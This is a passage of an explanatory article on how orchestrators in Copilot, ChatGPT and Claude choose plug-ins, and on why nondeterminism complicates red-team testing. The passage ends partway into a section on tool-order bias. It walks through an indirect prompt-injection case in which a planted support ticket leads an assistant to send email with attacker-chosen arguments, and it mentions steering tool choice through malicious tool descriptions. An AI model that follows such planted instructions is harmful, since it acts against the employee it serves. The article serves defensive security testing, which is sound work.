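# Orchestrators that choose plug-ins in generative AI applications, and how red teams test them

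## What an orchestrator does and why it matters to security testers

A generative AI application such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. One piece of that software, the orchestrator, gathers the context for a request, decides with the model's help which plug-ins to call, runs them and returns the results to the model. A plug-in is any outside component the orchestrator can call to fetch data or to act, such as by looking up a support ticket, sending an email or searching the web.

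Because a language model helps choose the plug-ins, the same request can lead to different plug-ins at different times. Most users will hardly notice, but it is a nuisance for security testers, since an attack that depends on one plug-in can work in the morning and fail in the afternoon even though nothing has changed.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company's office assistant has three plug-ins, for its ticket system, email and web search. An employee types "What tickets are assigned to me?" Microsoft's documentation for the Microsoft 365 Copilot orchestrator describes how Copilot handles nearly the same question, and the steps also apply to this smaller application.

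Copilot first runs security and responsible-AI checks on the question and ends the interaction if the question fails. The orchestrator then collects context from earlier turns of the conversation and from Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's mail, files and calendars. It adjusts the question using this context and sends it to the model. The model can answer directly when its built-in capabilities are enough, but it has no access to today's tickets, so it signals that more data is needed.

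Now the orchestrator has to find a suitable plug-in. The catalogue contains every plug-in installed and enabled for this employee, three in this example. Each has a plug-in description, which consists of its name, some explanatory text and notes on the parameters it accepts. The orchestrator compares the request with these descriptions and draws up a candidate set, the short list given to the model for this decision (in Copilot, at most five functions). It puts the candidate set into a new prompt with the question and the context. The model replies with the function it selects and the arguments for it, such as a search for this employee's open tickets.

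The orchestrator turns the model's reply into an API request, a structured message from one program to another. It passes the request to a component that Microsoft calls the tool initiator, which makes the first contact with the ticket system and brings back the result. The orchestrator adds the result to the context and calls the model again. If one of the tickets mentions an unfamiliar error code, the next round may use web search; if another refers to a customer's message, it may use email. The loop repeats until the model determines that it can write the final answer, which Copilot checks once more before the employee sees it.

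A run is one complete execution, from the typed question to the final answer. Its trace is the recorded sequence of plug-in calls, with their arguments. Testers need the trace because the answer on the screen may not show what happened. Microsoft warns that declarative agents, which are customised versions of Copilot, may stop responding when a single user turn triggers three or more different API actions, and that the third call may still complete on the backend. If that call sends an email, a tester who watches only the chat window will wrongly record that nothing was sent.

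### The orchestrator, the model, the plug-in and the access controls

A security test has to distinguish the model from the orchestrator, so saying that "the AI" looked up the tickets is too imprecise. In *ChatGPT plugins*, its 2023 announcement of the first plug-ins for ChatGPT, OpenAI pointed out that a language model on its own can only emit text, and that another process must act on any instructions in the text. The orchestrator is that process. In the ticket example, the model named a function and the orchestrator called it. If the employee gets a useless answer from the web, the model may have picked badly from a good list, or the orchestrator may have left the ticket plug-in off the list. These failures look the same to the user but need fixing in different places.

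The plug-in does the fetching or acting, often on a service that another company runs. It receives a call with arguments and returns a result. A flaw inside the ticket plug-in, such as a search that returns other people's tickets, would exist whichever model or orchestrator called it.

Access controls determine what a call can reach and whether a person must approve it first. They also affect which plug-ins are in the catalogue, since administrators can enable or disable individual ones. According to OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT*, installing a plugin does not bypass the permissions of the service behind it, and a plugin cannot use a connected app to reach content outside that connection's permissions. Approval is controlled by a separate setting. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only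 before important changes, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*.

None of these controls tests whether the orchestrator chose sensibly. The employee in the example is allowed to read their own email, so a call to the email plug-in passes the permission check even when the question was about tickets and didn't call for email. Many attacks on orchestrators rely on calls that are permitted but inappropriate.

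### Plugins, apps and plugins again

Product names for plug-ins have changed so often that two documents written a couple of years apart may use the same word for different things. OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. The same day, the software developer Willison (2023) guessed in *ChatGPT plugins* that the feature could launch a thousand startups or make them obsolete. These plugins were web APIs, each with a manifest file that described for the model what the API could do and how to call it. Users chose which third-party plugins to enable at the start of a conversation, and documentation for those plugins went into the model's context.

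The beta reached paying subscribers on 12 May 2023, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, knowledge and skills. Users could not start new conversations with the old plugins after 19 March 2024, and could continue existing ones only until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum.

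Meanwhile, every AI application still needed its own custom connection to every data source. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard meant to remove that need. A developer sets up a server that offers data and tools, and any AI application that follows the standard can connect to it as a client. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, noted that each server can present a list of tools to the model. This list matters to security testers because the orchestrator and the model choose tools based on the descriptions in it, and the people who write those descriptions may not be the people who run the application.

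OpenAI built its next generation on the same standard and launched it inside ChatGPT in October 2025 as "apps". Users can call an app by name, and ChatGPT can suggest one when it seems relevant. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) uses the example of house-hunting, with a property-listing app appearing in the chat. The company's "connectors" became apps too in December 2025. OpenAI returned to the word "plugin" in March 2026, when it added a plugin directory to Codex, its coding agent. It replaced ChatGPT's App Directory with a Plugin Directory in July, and in September it announced plans to retire custom GPTs and let their owners migrate to plugins.

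Unlike the 2023 version, OpenAI's 2026 plugin is a package that can hold connected apps, skills, templates for administrators and additions to the interface. Some packages hold only skills and connect to no outside service. OpenAI uses "skill" to mean a set of written instructions for a task, whereas in Microsoft's Copilot documentation a skill is a function with parameters that the orchestrator can call. A single OpenAI plugin may therefore contain several plug-ins in the general sense, or none that fetches anything. A test report should give the function, the service and the arguments from the trace, because "the plugin ran" doesn't identify what was called.

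The choice of plug-in has also shifted from the user toward the software. In 2023, ChatGPT users switched on particular plug-ins for a conversation. ChatGPT now uses any installed plug-in automatically when it seems relevant, although users can still pick one with an @ mention. Workspace administrators can also install plug-ins for everyone.

### Red teams and planted instructions

A red team is a group of people with permission to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses before others do. In AI companies, the work goes beyond classic break-ins. When OpenAI prepared the first ChatGPT plugins, its internal and external red teamers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information sent to them. OpenAI used these findings to design restrictions and to justify a gradual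 release. Red teams often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal under stated conditions. The goal and conditions both matter because getting a model to draft an email to the attacker is different from getting the application to send it, and a rate measured with three plug-ins may not hold with thirty.

In plain prompt injection, the attacker types manipulative instructions into the chat. Indirect prompt injection plants them in content that the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or, in the running example, a support ticket. Many ticket systems accept tickets from outside the company, so an attacker can file one containing instructions for an AI assistant. When the employee asks about their tickets, the ticket plug-in returns the planted text along with the genuine entries, and the orchestrator places all of it in the model's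 context. The model may follow the planted instructions as if they came from the employee, and on the next round of the loop the orchestrator may call the email plug-in with arguments the attacker chose. The attacker has no account on the system and no access to anyone's mail, but the orchestrator acts on behalf of an employee who has both.

This attack works only if the orchestrator calls the ticket plug-in, the planted ticket is among the results, the model follows the instructions in it, and the email plug-in is available on the next round. If a test ends with no email sent, the attack could have failed at any of these points.

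### Attacks that do not repeat exactly

In February 2024, after its AI red team had spent about a year testing generative AI systems before their release, Microsoft described how this work differs from testing older software. Repeating the same attack path against a traditional system would likely give similar results, but generative AI systems have "multiple layers of non-determinism", so the same input can produce different outputs. Microsoft named four sources of this variation: the application-specific logic, the model itself, the orchestrator and the input. The orchestrator can engage different extensions or plug-ins, and small variations in the wording of the input can change the outcome.

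Testers can avoid differences in prompt wording by sending exactly the same text each time, but the last of these, the orchestrator's choice of plug-in, can change even then. This disrupts a test more than a change in the phrasing of an answer would, because it can alter which code runs, which data enters the model's context and which outside service receives a message. In the ticket example, the ticket system probably emails people when they get a new ticket, so the inbox is a reasonable place to look for the answer. If the orchestrator calls the email plug-in on one run, the model never reads the planted ticket. The attack then fails for a reason unrelated to the model's resistance to it, and may still succeed when another employee asks the same question.

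Microsoft's statement is good evidence that experienced testers run into the variation in practice, but it gives no figures, so it doesn't show how often an orchestrator switches plug-ins. Microsoft also noted in the same source that red teams have to test generative AI systems for security failures and responsible-AI failures, such as unfair or ungrounded content, at the same time. It added that the systems vary widely in architecture, from standalone applications to features inside existing products, and that their inputs and outputs can be text, audio, images or video.

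Microsoft automates parts of its red-team work with PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, whose developers for some time used the word "orchestrator" for a component on the attacker's side. The PyRIT orchestrators that Lundeen (2024) described take a target, a second model that generates the attack prompts, a maximum number of conversation turns and a scorer that evaluates whether the attack achieved its objective. They do not choose the target's plug-ins. Microsoft's later PyRIT documentation calls such components "attacks", but older code and write-ups keep the earlier name. In a PyRIT log from 2024, "The orchestrator sent the prompt" therefore refers to the testing tool, not to a component of the application under test.

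A tester who runs the ticket attack ten times and sees the orchestrator call the email plug-in in three of them still needs to know how the orchestrator and the model made their choice, and why it changed when the request did not. The tester also needs to know what they can conclude from those ten runs about an eleventh, or about an attacker who can try a thousand times.

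## How an orchestrator chooses a plug-in

The choice of a plug-in can go wrong in the catalogue, the candidate set, the model's pick or the call itself. A tester who wants to know why an assistant searched an employee's email instead of the ticket system has to check each of these in turn.

### Fixing the catalogue

A developer who builds a declarative agent around an MCP server normally has to import the server's tool list and write it into the agent's manifest before publishing the package, and every user gets the same list. To add a tool or reword a description, the developer must resubmit the agent, and Microsoft estimates that such a change takes days to weeks to reach users.

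Microsoft's newer alternative, dynamic tool discovery, fetches the tools from the server at run time in each session. Microsoft is introducing it first for agents that it publishes. The server can tailor the list to the signed-in user, for example by role, so two testers with different roles may get different tools. The list can also change without anyone republishing the agent. Before a new or changed tool becomes active, Microsoft's classifiers screen it for harmful content and planted instructions. Administrators see a banner on the details page of any agent that uses dynamic tool discovery. They can't turn the feature off separately, so an administrator who doesn't want it has to block the whole agent.

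### Five slots in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot narrows the catalogue by searching it for functions that fit the request. Functions come in groups that Microsoft calls actions, so a "Mail" action might hold one function for searching messages and another for sending them. The search has up to five slots to fill, and Microsoft gives the order in which it fills them:

1. Functions whose own name contains an exact word from the request.
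2. Functions whose description matches the request in meaning.
3. All the functions of any action whose name contains an exact word from the request.
4. All the functions of any action whose name matches the request in meaning.

Two texts can match in meaning without sharing any words, so "support request" can match "ticket". Software usually finds such matches by turning both texts into lists of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. The search stops once all five slots are full, so a function with the right word in its name has an advantage over one with a better description.

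Suppose an agent has four actions with eight functions in total, and three employees ask it about their pending work. Ana asks, "What tickets are assigned to me?" Ben asks, "Is there any mail about tickets assigned to me?" Carla asks, "What work is waiting in my planner and mail?" The table shows the step at which each function gets a slot, assuming the orchestrator matches meanings roughly as a human reader would.

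| Function | Action | Description | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_tickets` | Helpdesk | Searches support requests by owner or status | step 1 | step 1 | no slot |
| `export_report` | Helpdesk | Produces monthly figures on response times | step 4 | perhaps step 4 | no slot |
| `search_mail` | Mail | Searches the user's inbox | no slot | step 1 | step 1 |
| `send_mail` | Mail | Sends an email to chosen recipients | no slot | step 1 | step 1 |
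| `list_tasks` | Planner | Lists work assigned to the user | step 2 | step 2 | step 2 |
| `add_reminder` | Planner | Sets an alert for a chosen date | step 4 | perhaps step 4 | step 3 |
| `share_plan` | Planner | Gives a colleague access to a project plan | step 4 | perhaps step 4 | step 3 |
| `search_web` | Web | Looks up public web pages | no slot | no slot | no slot |

Ana's word "tickets" appears in the name of `find_tickets`, and "assigned to me" resembles the description of `list_tasks`. She names no action, so step 3 adds nothing. In step 4, "Helpdesk" is close in meaning to "tickets", and "Planner" is close to "assigned to me", so the other functions of those two actions fill the last three slots. The model gets three functions of little use to Ana and no way to read or send email.

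Ben's request adds the word "mail", which brings in both email functions at step 1. These two functions, `find_tickets` and `list_tasks` fill four slots, and three other functions are tied for the fifth. Microsoft doesn't say how the orchestrator breaks such ties.

Carla never mentions tickets. The search fills two of her slots from the word "mail", one from the description of `list_tasks` and two from the word "planner". The search ends before step 4, so the orchestrator never compares her request with the name "Helpdesk". The model therefore can't read the planted ticket in Carla's first round.

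Ana's model can read the planted ticket, but `send_mail` isn't available to it on the first round. The second round is less clear. Microsoft says the model sees each result and decides again, but doesn't say whether the orchestrator searches the catalogue again each time, or which text it would match. If it searched again using the updated context, the word "mail" in the planted ticket could bring `send_mail` into the candidate set. A tester can check this by comparing runs with and without the word in the ticket.

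Microsoft has changed the procedure at least once. In November 2024 it listed the same four steps, but matching on function descriptions was still in private preview, so agents outside the preview relied on names alone. Without description matching, `list_tasks` would have been one of four candidates for Ben's last two slots. By April 2026 Microsoft had dropped the preview restriction.

A bigger difficulty is that Microsoft's overview of plugins for declarative agents describes the narrowing quite differently. An agent with up to five plugins always has all of them in its prompt. Only an agent with more than five uses matching, which compares the request with each plugin's overall description and ignores the individual functions. When a plugin matches, the model receives all its functions, although Microsoft warns that response quality might fall with more than ten.

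The invented agent has only four plugins in this sense, so the model would receive all eight functions regardless of who asked, and the wording would matter only when the model chose among them. Both descriptions concern declarative agents, and Microsoft doesn't reconcile them. One may be out of date.

A tester can get direct evidence from the debugging view described in Microsoft's *Use developer mode to test and debug agents*. The view shows a card listing the actions configured for the agent, the functions that matched the request, the functions selected and the details of each execution. If the card for a four-plugin agent shows different matched functions for Ana and Carla, the five-slot description fits better. The card doesn't appear when the orchestrator needs no outside data or when Microsoft is limiting traffic, and heavy traffic can also cause a report that no function was selected.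 A function missing from one run is therefore weak evidence that the search rejected it.

### The model's pick and its arguments

Once the candidate set is in the prompt, the model chooses by reading it. Microsoft has not published how the model in Microsoft 365 Copilot weighs names against descriptions, but it has a detailed exercise for Copilot Studio, its low-code product for building agents.

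In Microsoft's *Orchestration with Copilot Studio*, a sample agent looks up a company's customer accounts and the people who work there. When a user asks which accounts are in Texas, the planner (Microsoft's name for the model-driven part of the orchestrator) picks the "Find Account" tool. It sends the search term "TX" because the argument's description asks for a two-letter state code in capitals. If it had sent "Texas", the search would have found nothing, and a tester who saw only the empty answer could easily have blamed the choice of tool instead of the argument.

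The user then asks for all the details "on them". The planner resolves "them" to the four accounts it has just found and calls "Get Account Details" once for each. When the user asks for the job title of the primary contact of "the 2nd one", the planner supplies that person's name. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio's planner draws such details from the last ten turns of the conversation. A tester who replays one message without the earlier conversation is therefore giving the planner different input.

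Microsoft has changed its advice about what most affects which plug-in an orchestrator chooses. *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)* called the description the most important factor. In its later guidance on generative orchestration, Microsoft says that names matter most and that a tool called "TranslateText" is more likely to be chosen than one called "Flow1". The Copilot Studio exercise also treats names as most important and uses descriptions to distinguish tools with similar names. Microsoft gives no measurements to support either claim, so testers should vary names and descriptions separately to find out which matters more in a particular application.

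Similar names also cause mistakes. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that the most common failures were picking the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools had names like "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". Confusing those two could send a private message to a whole group. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%.

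Microsoft warns that overlapping descriptions may also cause an agent to try several things at once. A test that records only whether the expected plug-in ran would miss the extra calls.

The builder can also influence the choice through the agent's general instructions, which the planner reads on every turn, but some steps seem to come from defaults that Microsoft hasn't documented. In *Developer's guide to declarative agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Connell (2026) described an agent for handling leave requests whose instructions included the identifier of the right policy document. The agent still kept searching the company's files and reporting that it couldn't find the document. Connell concluded that Copilot searches first by default, and got round this by telling the agent to skip the search and open the file. This is one developer's experience with one agent, but it suggests that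 a call can appear in a trace without the model having weighed it against the alternatives.

### Running the call and deciding again

After the model names a function and its arguments, the orchestrator may still need the user's approval to call it. Copilot asks before it sends data to a plugin for the first time, and the user can allow this once or always. After that, functions that only retrieve data run without confirmation by default, while functions that modify data require it. Plugin developers can override both defaults. If the outside service requires a login, Copilot fetches a stored credential or prompts the user to sign in.

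Even after Copilot selects a plug-in, the call can fail because the plug-in's API takes longer than ten seconds to respond or because Copilot fails to assign values to the function's parameters. In the second case, the debugging card shows a selected function with failed or missing execution details. Both kinds of failure count toward how often the model chose a plug-in, but not toward how often an attack reached the outside service.

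If the call succeeds, the result is added to the context and the model chooses the next step. The number of rounds depends on the orchestrator. Connell describes Microsoft 365 Copilot as sending two requests to the model for each prompt: one to identify the data needed and one to write the answer from that data. Microsoft's own description allows any number of rounds.

Copilot Studio has offered both designs. Microsoft calls its standard planner single-pass, meaning that it picks its tools for each turn from the user's intent. An experimental feature called Enhanced Task Completion replaces this with a loop in which the agent plans, calls a tool, checks the result and decides whether the task is finished. A prompt that led to one call under the standard planner may lead to several under the loop. This difference could decide whether the planted ticket triggers an extra call. A planner that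 settles all its calls before reading any results is unlikely to add one because of the ticket, whereas a loop runs the model again with the ticket's text in its input. Switching on the feature also removed the activity view that shows which tools the standard planner chose, so testers had to observe a more complicated process in a less familiar way.

In Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and receives their results, which would usually go straight back to the model. In Anthropic's example, a manager asks which members of a team of 20 have overspent their travel budgets. The program fetches more than 2,000 expense items, adds them up and returns only the two or three names the model needs. The trace for such a run can include records the model never read. If an attacker had planted instructions in one expense item, the trace would show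 the call that fetched it, but the instructions could influence the model only if the program passed them on.

### Trigger phrases and planners in Copilot Studio

Older orchestrators left much less to a model. In Copilot Studio's classic mode, the builder writes scripted conversations, called topics, and gives each a set of trigger phrases. The agent compares the user's words with these phrases and tries to find a single topic to answer with. It can call an action only where the builder has put that call into a topic, according to Microsoft's comparison of the two modes. If no topic fits, the agent can search its knowledge sources.

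In generative mode, the planner chooses topics, actions and knowledge sources by their names and descriptions, and can combine several for one request. It also writes its own questions when an argument is missing. Builders no longer have to foresee each route to an action, but this means testers can't find every route by reading the scripts. For example, if no topic calls the email action, no request can reach it in classic mode, however it is worded, while in generative mode the action is available to any request that seems to need it.

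According to Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience*, builders can still choose between the two modes in the classic version of the product, but agents created in the new version all use one enhanced orchestration runtime and have no topics. Builders can't transfer agents between the versions. Microsoft recommends the classic version for anyone who needs precise control over each step of a conversation.

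Microsoft now calls the layer between the model and the agent a "harness". Microsoft's *New and improved*, a 2026 product update, announced the general release of the GitHub Copilot harness, which helps determine when to call the model, what context to give it and which tools to use, and changes its plan as it goes. An editors' note from Microsoft (2026) says that this harness is now called the Microsoft Copilot harness. *Copilot Studio harnesses* (Pentyala, 2026) also lists a standard harness for rule-based agents and a third for extending Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat.

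Connell gave the same configuration and query to a declarative agent and a Copilot Studio agent, which ran on different orchestrators at the time. The declarative agent returned 10 to 15 SharePoint documents and the Copilot Studio agent about three, and Connell found no setting that would change this. This suggests that an attacker's planted document would have had a better chance of reaching the model in the declarative agent, and that test results from one Microsoft product may not hold for another. The comparison concerns document search, so it doesn't show that the two orchestrators pick different plug-ins.

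### The signals OpenAI lists for ChatGPT

OpenAI gives less detail than Microsoft about the order of events in ChatGPT, but more about what the model considers. According to *Discovery*, OpenAI's guide for developers whose apps connect to ChatGPT, the model considers the conversation so far, including results from earlier tool calls, the user's memories (facts that ChatGPT has kept from previous chats) and any stated preference for a tool. It also considers whether the user has asked for a brand by name or a search result has cited it, and uses the names, descriptions and parameter notes that the developer wrote. The choice also depends on whether the user has already linked the app, which means giving ChatGPT access to it.

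OpenAI does not say how much each signal counts. It does say that ChatGPT automatically brings up an app if the user's prompt begins with the app's name, and might suggest the app if the name comes later. When no linked tool is an obvious match, the model uses its built-in capabilities.

Two employees can send ChatGPT the same question about tickets while every other signal on the list differs. One may have linked the ticket system and discussed a support case a minute earlier, while the other has linked only email and started a fresh chat. A tester therefore needs to record the context of a ChatGPT run as well as its prompt, including the linked apps, the memories and the earlier turns. Copilot's documented matching depends much more visibly on the words of the request, although Copilot also adjusts the request for context before passing it on.

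### Letting the model search the catalogue

With Anthropic's tool search, the model, Claude, also helps narrow the choice of tools. The developer sends the full catalogue of definitions with every request but marks most of the tools as deferred. Claude's context initially contains only the search tool and the few tools left unmarked. When Claude needs another tool, it writes a search query, and Anthropic's software searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred tools. By default, the software adds the full definitions of up to five matches to Claude's context, and Claude chooses from these.

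Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes two built-in kinds of search. One uses text-matching patterns called regular expressions, and the other accepts ordinary language and ranks the tools with a keyword formula called BM25. Developers can also supply their own search, including one that matches by meaning. Five results is typical, but Claude can request anywhere from one to 10,000, whereas Copilot has a maximum of five slots.

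Copilot's orchestrator matches the user's request against the catalogue. With Anthropic's tool search, the match depends on search terms Claude writes. An employee who asks "What's waiting for me?" may get the ticket tool if Claude searches for "ticket", but may not if it searches for "inbox". The tester can check a log of Claude's searches to see which term it used.

Tools that Claude has found remain available later in the conversation without another search. The candidate set can therefore grow, and an email tool found for a harmless request may still be available when Claude reads a planted ticket. Anthropic also advises developers to keep their three to five most frequently used tools loaded from the start, which makes those tools candidates for every request, whether or not they suit it.

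Anthropic introduced tool search because long lists of tools take up many tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and lead to worse choices of tool. In one example with more than 50 tools, the starting text came to about 77,000 tokens. Tool search cut this to about 8,700 by loading three to five relevant tools on demand. Anthropic says Claude's ability to pick the right tool begins to decline once 30 to 50 tools are available.

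The best figures on this are from late 2025. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. It removed about half of Opus 4's errors and about two fifths of Opus 4.5's. Anthropic didn't give the number of tasks or the size of the libraries. It also didn't separate wrong tool choices from other mistakes, so the figures measure success on whole tasks, not just tool choice.

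By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation covered much stronger models, up to Claude Fable 5.2. It kept the warning about 30 to 50 tools but gave no newer accuracy percentages. Accuracy without tool search had risen from 49% to 79.5% between two models, which suggests that current models would score higher, so the 2025 figures are not a sound basis for estimating today's error rate.

### Installed, candidate, called and permitted

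Testers often say that an application "has access to" a plug-in, which can mean four things. The plug-in may be installed, meaning it is in the catalogue. It may be a candidate, meaning the model can see it for the current decision. The orchestrator may have called it. Or the call may have had permission to do what it attempted.

These don't always occur together. In the worked example, `search_web` is installed but isn't a candidate for any of the three employees. `send_mail` is a candidate for Carla, but the model has no reason to call it. In Connell's example of a call without permission, an agent has the right to write to every SharePoint site, but its attempt fails on any site the signed-in user can't write to. Permission can also depend on a click, as when Copilot asks the user to confirm a change. A classic Copilot Studio agent can call an action from inside a topic without a model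 first considering that action as a candidate.

The distinctions are hardest to apply to a plug-in that the orchestrator never calls, such as a currency converter that someone installed and nobody has used since. It doesn't appear in any trace, and no permission check blocks it because it never runs. A tester who uses recorded calls to list the plug-ins at risk will miss it.

If the converter is a candidate, however, the model reads its description every time it makes a decision. OpenAI tells developers that linked tools are "always on in the model's context", so in ChatGPT the model would read the description of every linked app. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, if Microsoft's plugin overview is right, the model would always read the converter's description when the agent has five or fewer plugins. If the five-slot procedure is right, the model would read it only for requests where the converter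 gets a slot. With Anthropic's tool search, a deferred converter stays out of the context until one of Claude's searches finds it.

Anthropic's accuracy figures are evidence that such idle descriptions affect the model's choice. Its tests used the same tools with and without tool search, and a large part of the difference was how many definitions the model had to read at once. The search step itself may account for some of the improvement. Still, if hiding irrelevant definitions helps the model choose, showing them must sometimes make it choose wrongly, even when their authors meant no harm. A malicious author could write a description to steer the model's use of other plug-ins.

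The converter is therefore installed and sometimes a candidate, but it has never been called and may have no permission to do anything important. It can still change what the application does with the employee's email. To detect this, a tester has to save the candidate set for each decision with the trace and repeat some runs with the converter uninstalled.

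## Why the same request can call different plug-ins

Suppose a tester sends "What tickets are assigned to me?" to an office assistant ten times, and the traces show the ticket plug-in on seven runs and the email plug-in on three. Either the application chose differently on identical input, or the input changed without the tester noticing. The second explanation is easy to miss because the typed question is only a small part of what the model reads.

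If the input was identical, only more runs will show how often the orchestrator chooses each plug-in. If something changed, the tester may be able to find it, and the choice may then turn out to be quite predictable.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. The model chooses a plug-in by writing its name, so that choice is also sampled. If `find_tickets` has a probability of 60% and `search_mail` 40%, about four in ten identical requests will call `search_mail`.

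Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. The software divides each score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. If the split between two tokens is 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1, it becomes about 69 to 31 at 0.5 and 55 to 45 at 2. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so software then always takes the token with the highest score.

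A tester who has only a product's chat window usually can't set the temperature to zero, and doing so can also change how well the system works. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero. A red team that tested this agent at zero would be testing a noticeably weaker system than the one people use.

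Sometimes the temperature setting doesn't take full effect. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and got identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. The cloud service didn't fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the same model averaged 3.2 different sequences in ten runs. A tester who stopped at the first result would have thought that Gemini almost always took the same actions.

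### Why temperature zero does not guarantee a repeat

Computers store most numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

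A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the fastest way to organise the sums depends on the size of the batch. With few requests, the server may split one long sum among several processor cores and then combine the parts, while with many it may give each sum to a single core. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, so the scores can differ slightly. A tester who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different scores if more people are using the service the second time.

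Some researchers, including Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the differences partly to the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a chip finish their work. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, pointing out that a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't settle the question because they compared different batch sizes, chip types and numbers of chips. The dispute makes no practical difference to a tester, since users of a hosted model control none of these factors.

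To measure this effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight giving it as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the model's calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, which is strong evidence that batch size had caused the differences.

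Rounding differences are small, so they usually change which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run of the same question, with a different hardware or batch setting, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software chose the more likely token both times, so the two answers diverged.

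The same thing can happen with the names of two plug-ins. If the probability of `find_tickets` is only a hundredth of a percentage point higher than that of `search_mail`, a busier server may be enough to make the model choose `search_mail` instead. At temperature zero, the model should still choose `find_tickets` when the probabilities are 95% and 5%, however busy the server is. Requests that suit two plug-ins about equally well are therefore the most likely to call different ones when repeated.

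The near-tie can also come earlier, in the reasoning that many models write before they act. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from a task in Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Both then called the same command-line tool, but the first searched a single file and the second a whole directory. The first run ended in a broken patch and the second in a correct one, although "check" is not inherently a better start than "search". A tester who read only the tool calls would have had trouble seeing where the runs diverged.

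Temperature zero does still help. In a small test with 20 questions and five runs of each, Mehta counted the different sequences of actions per question:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Two of the four models always repeated their actions at temperature zero, but Llama still averaged more than two different sequences in five runs. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (October 2026) notes that repeated calls may still differ under settings meant to prevent it. It argues that this matters only when the difference affects the process that depends on the model. In a security test, a call to a different plug-in matters more than a rephrased answer, which usually makes no difference to the result.

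### Changes the tester did not notice

Testers can easily change the input themselves. If someone makes all ten attempts in one conversation, the input for the second attempt includes the question, plug-in results and answer from the first. Starting a new chat doesn't necessarily clear everything, because ChatGPT's memories carry over. OpenAI tells app developers that its software relies on "past usage" as well as tool descriptions, but doesn't explain how. A morning of harmless ticket questions might therefore make ChatGPT more likely to choose the ticket app in the afternoon.

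Testers may have different linked accounts and roles, and the data may change between runs even for one tester using one account. Mehta points out that runs stop being independent when a tool, such as a shared database, keeps changes from earlier runs. A successful ticket attack has this effect because it leaves a sent email in the mailbox, where a later search may find it.

The catalogue can change too. If an administrator installs a plug-in with a function called `close_tickets`, the five-slot search that Microsoft describes for Copilot would give that function a slot at the first step because its name contains "tickets". It would replace a function that used to be a candidate. An update to an existing plug-in could have the same effect by renaming a function or rewriting its description.

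A platform update can change which plug-in a request calls, even if neither the tester nor the plug-in's developer has changed anything. For example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to read the general instructions an MCP server sends when it first connects, and to use them alongside the tool descriptions to understand how tools work together. Instructions that a server might have been sending for months could then start to affect which tool ChatGPT picked.

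### Favourites among equivalent tools

The order of the tools in the prompt affects which one the model calls, though it shouldn't. For *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of five tools whose tools could all do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They wrote 100 requests for each group and tested seven models. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

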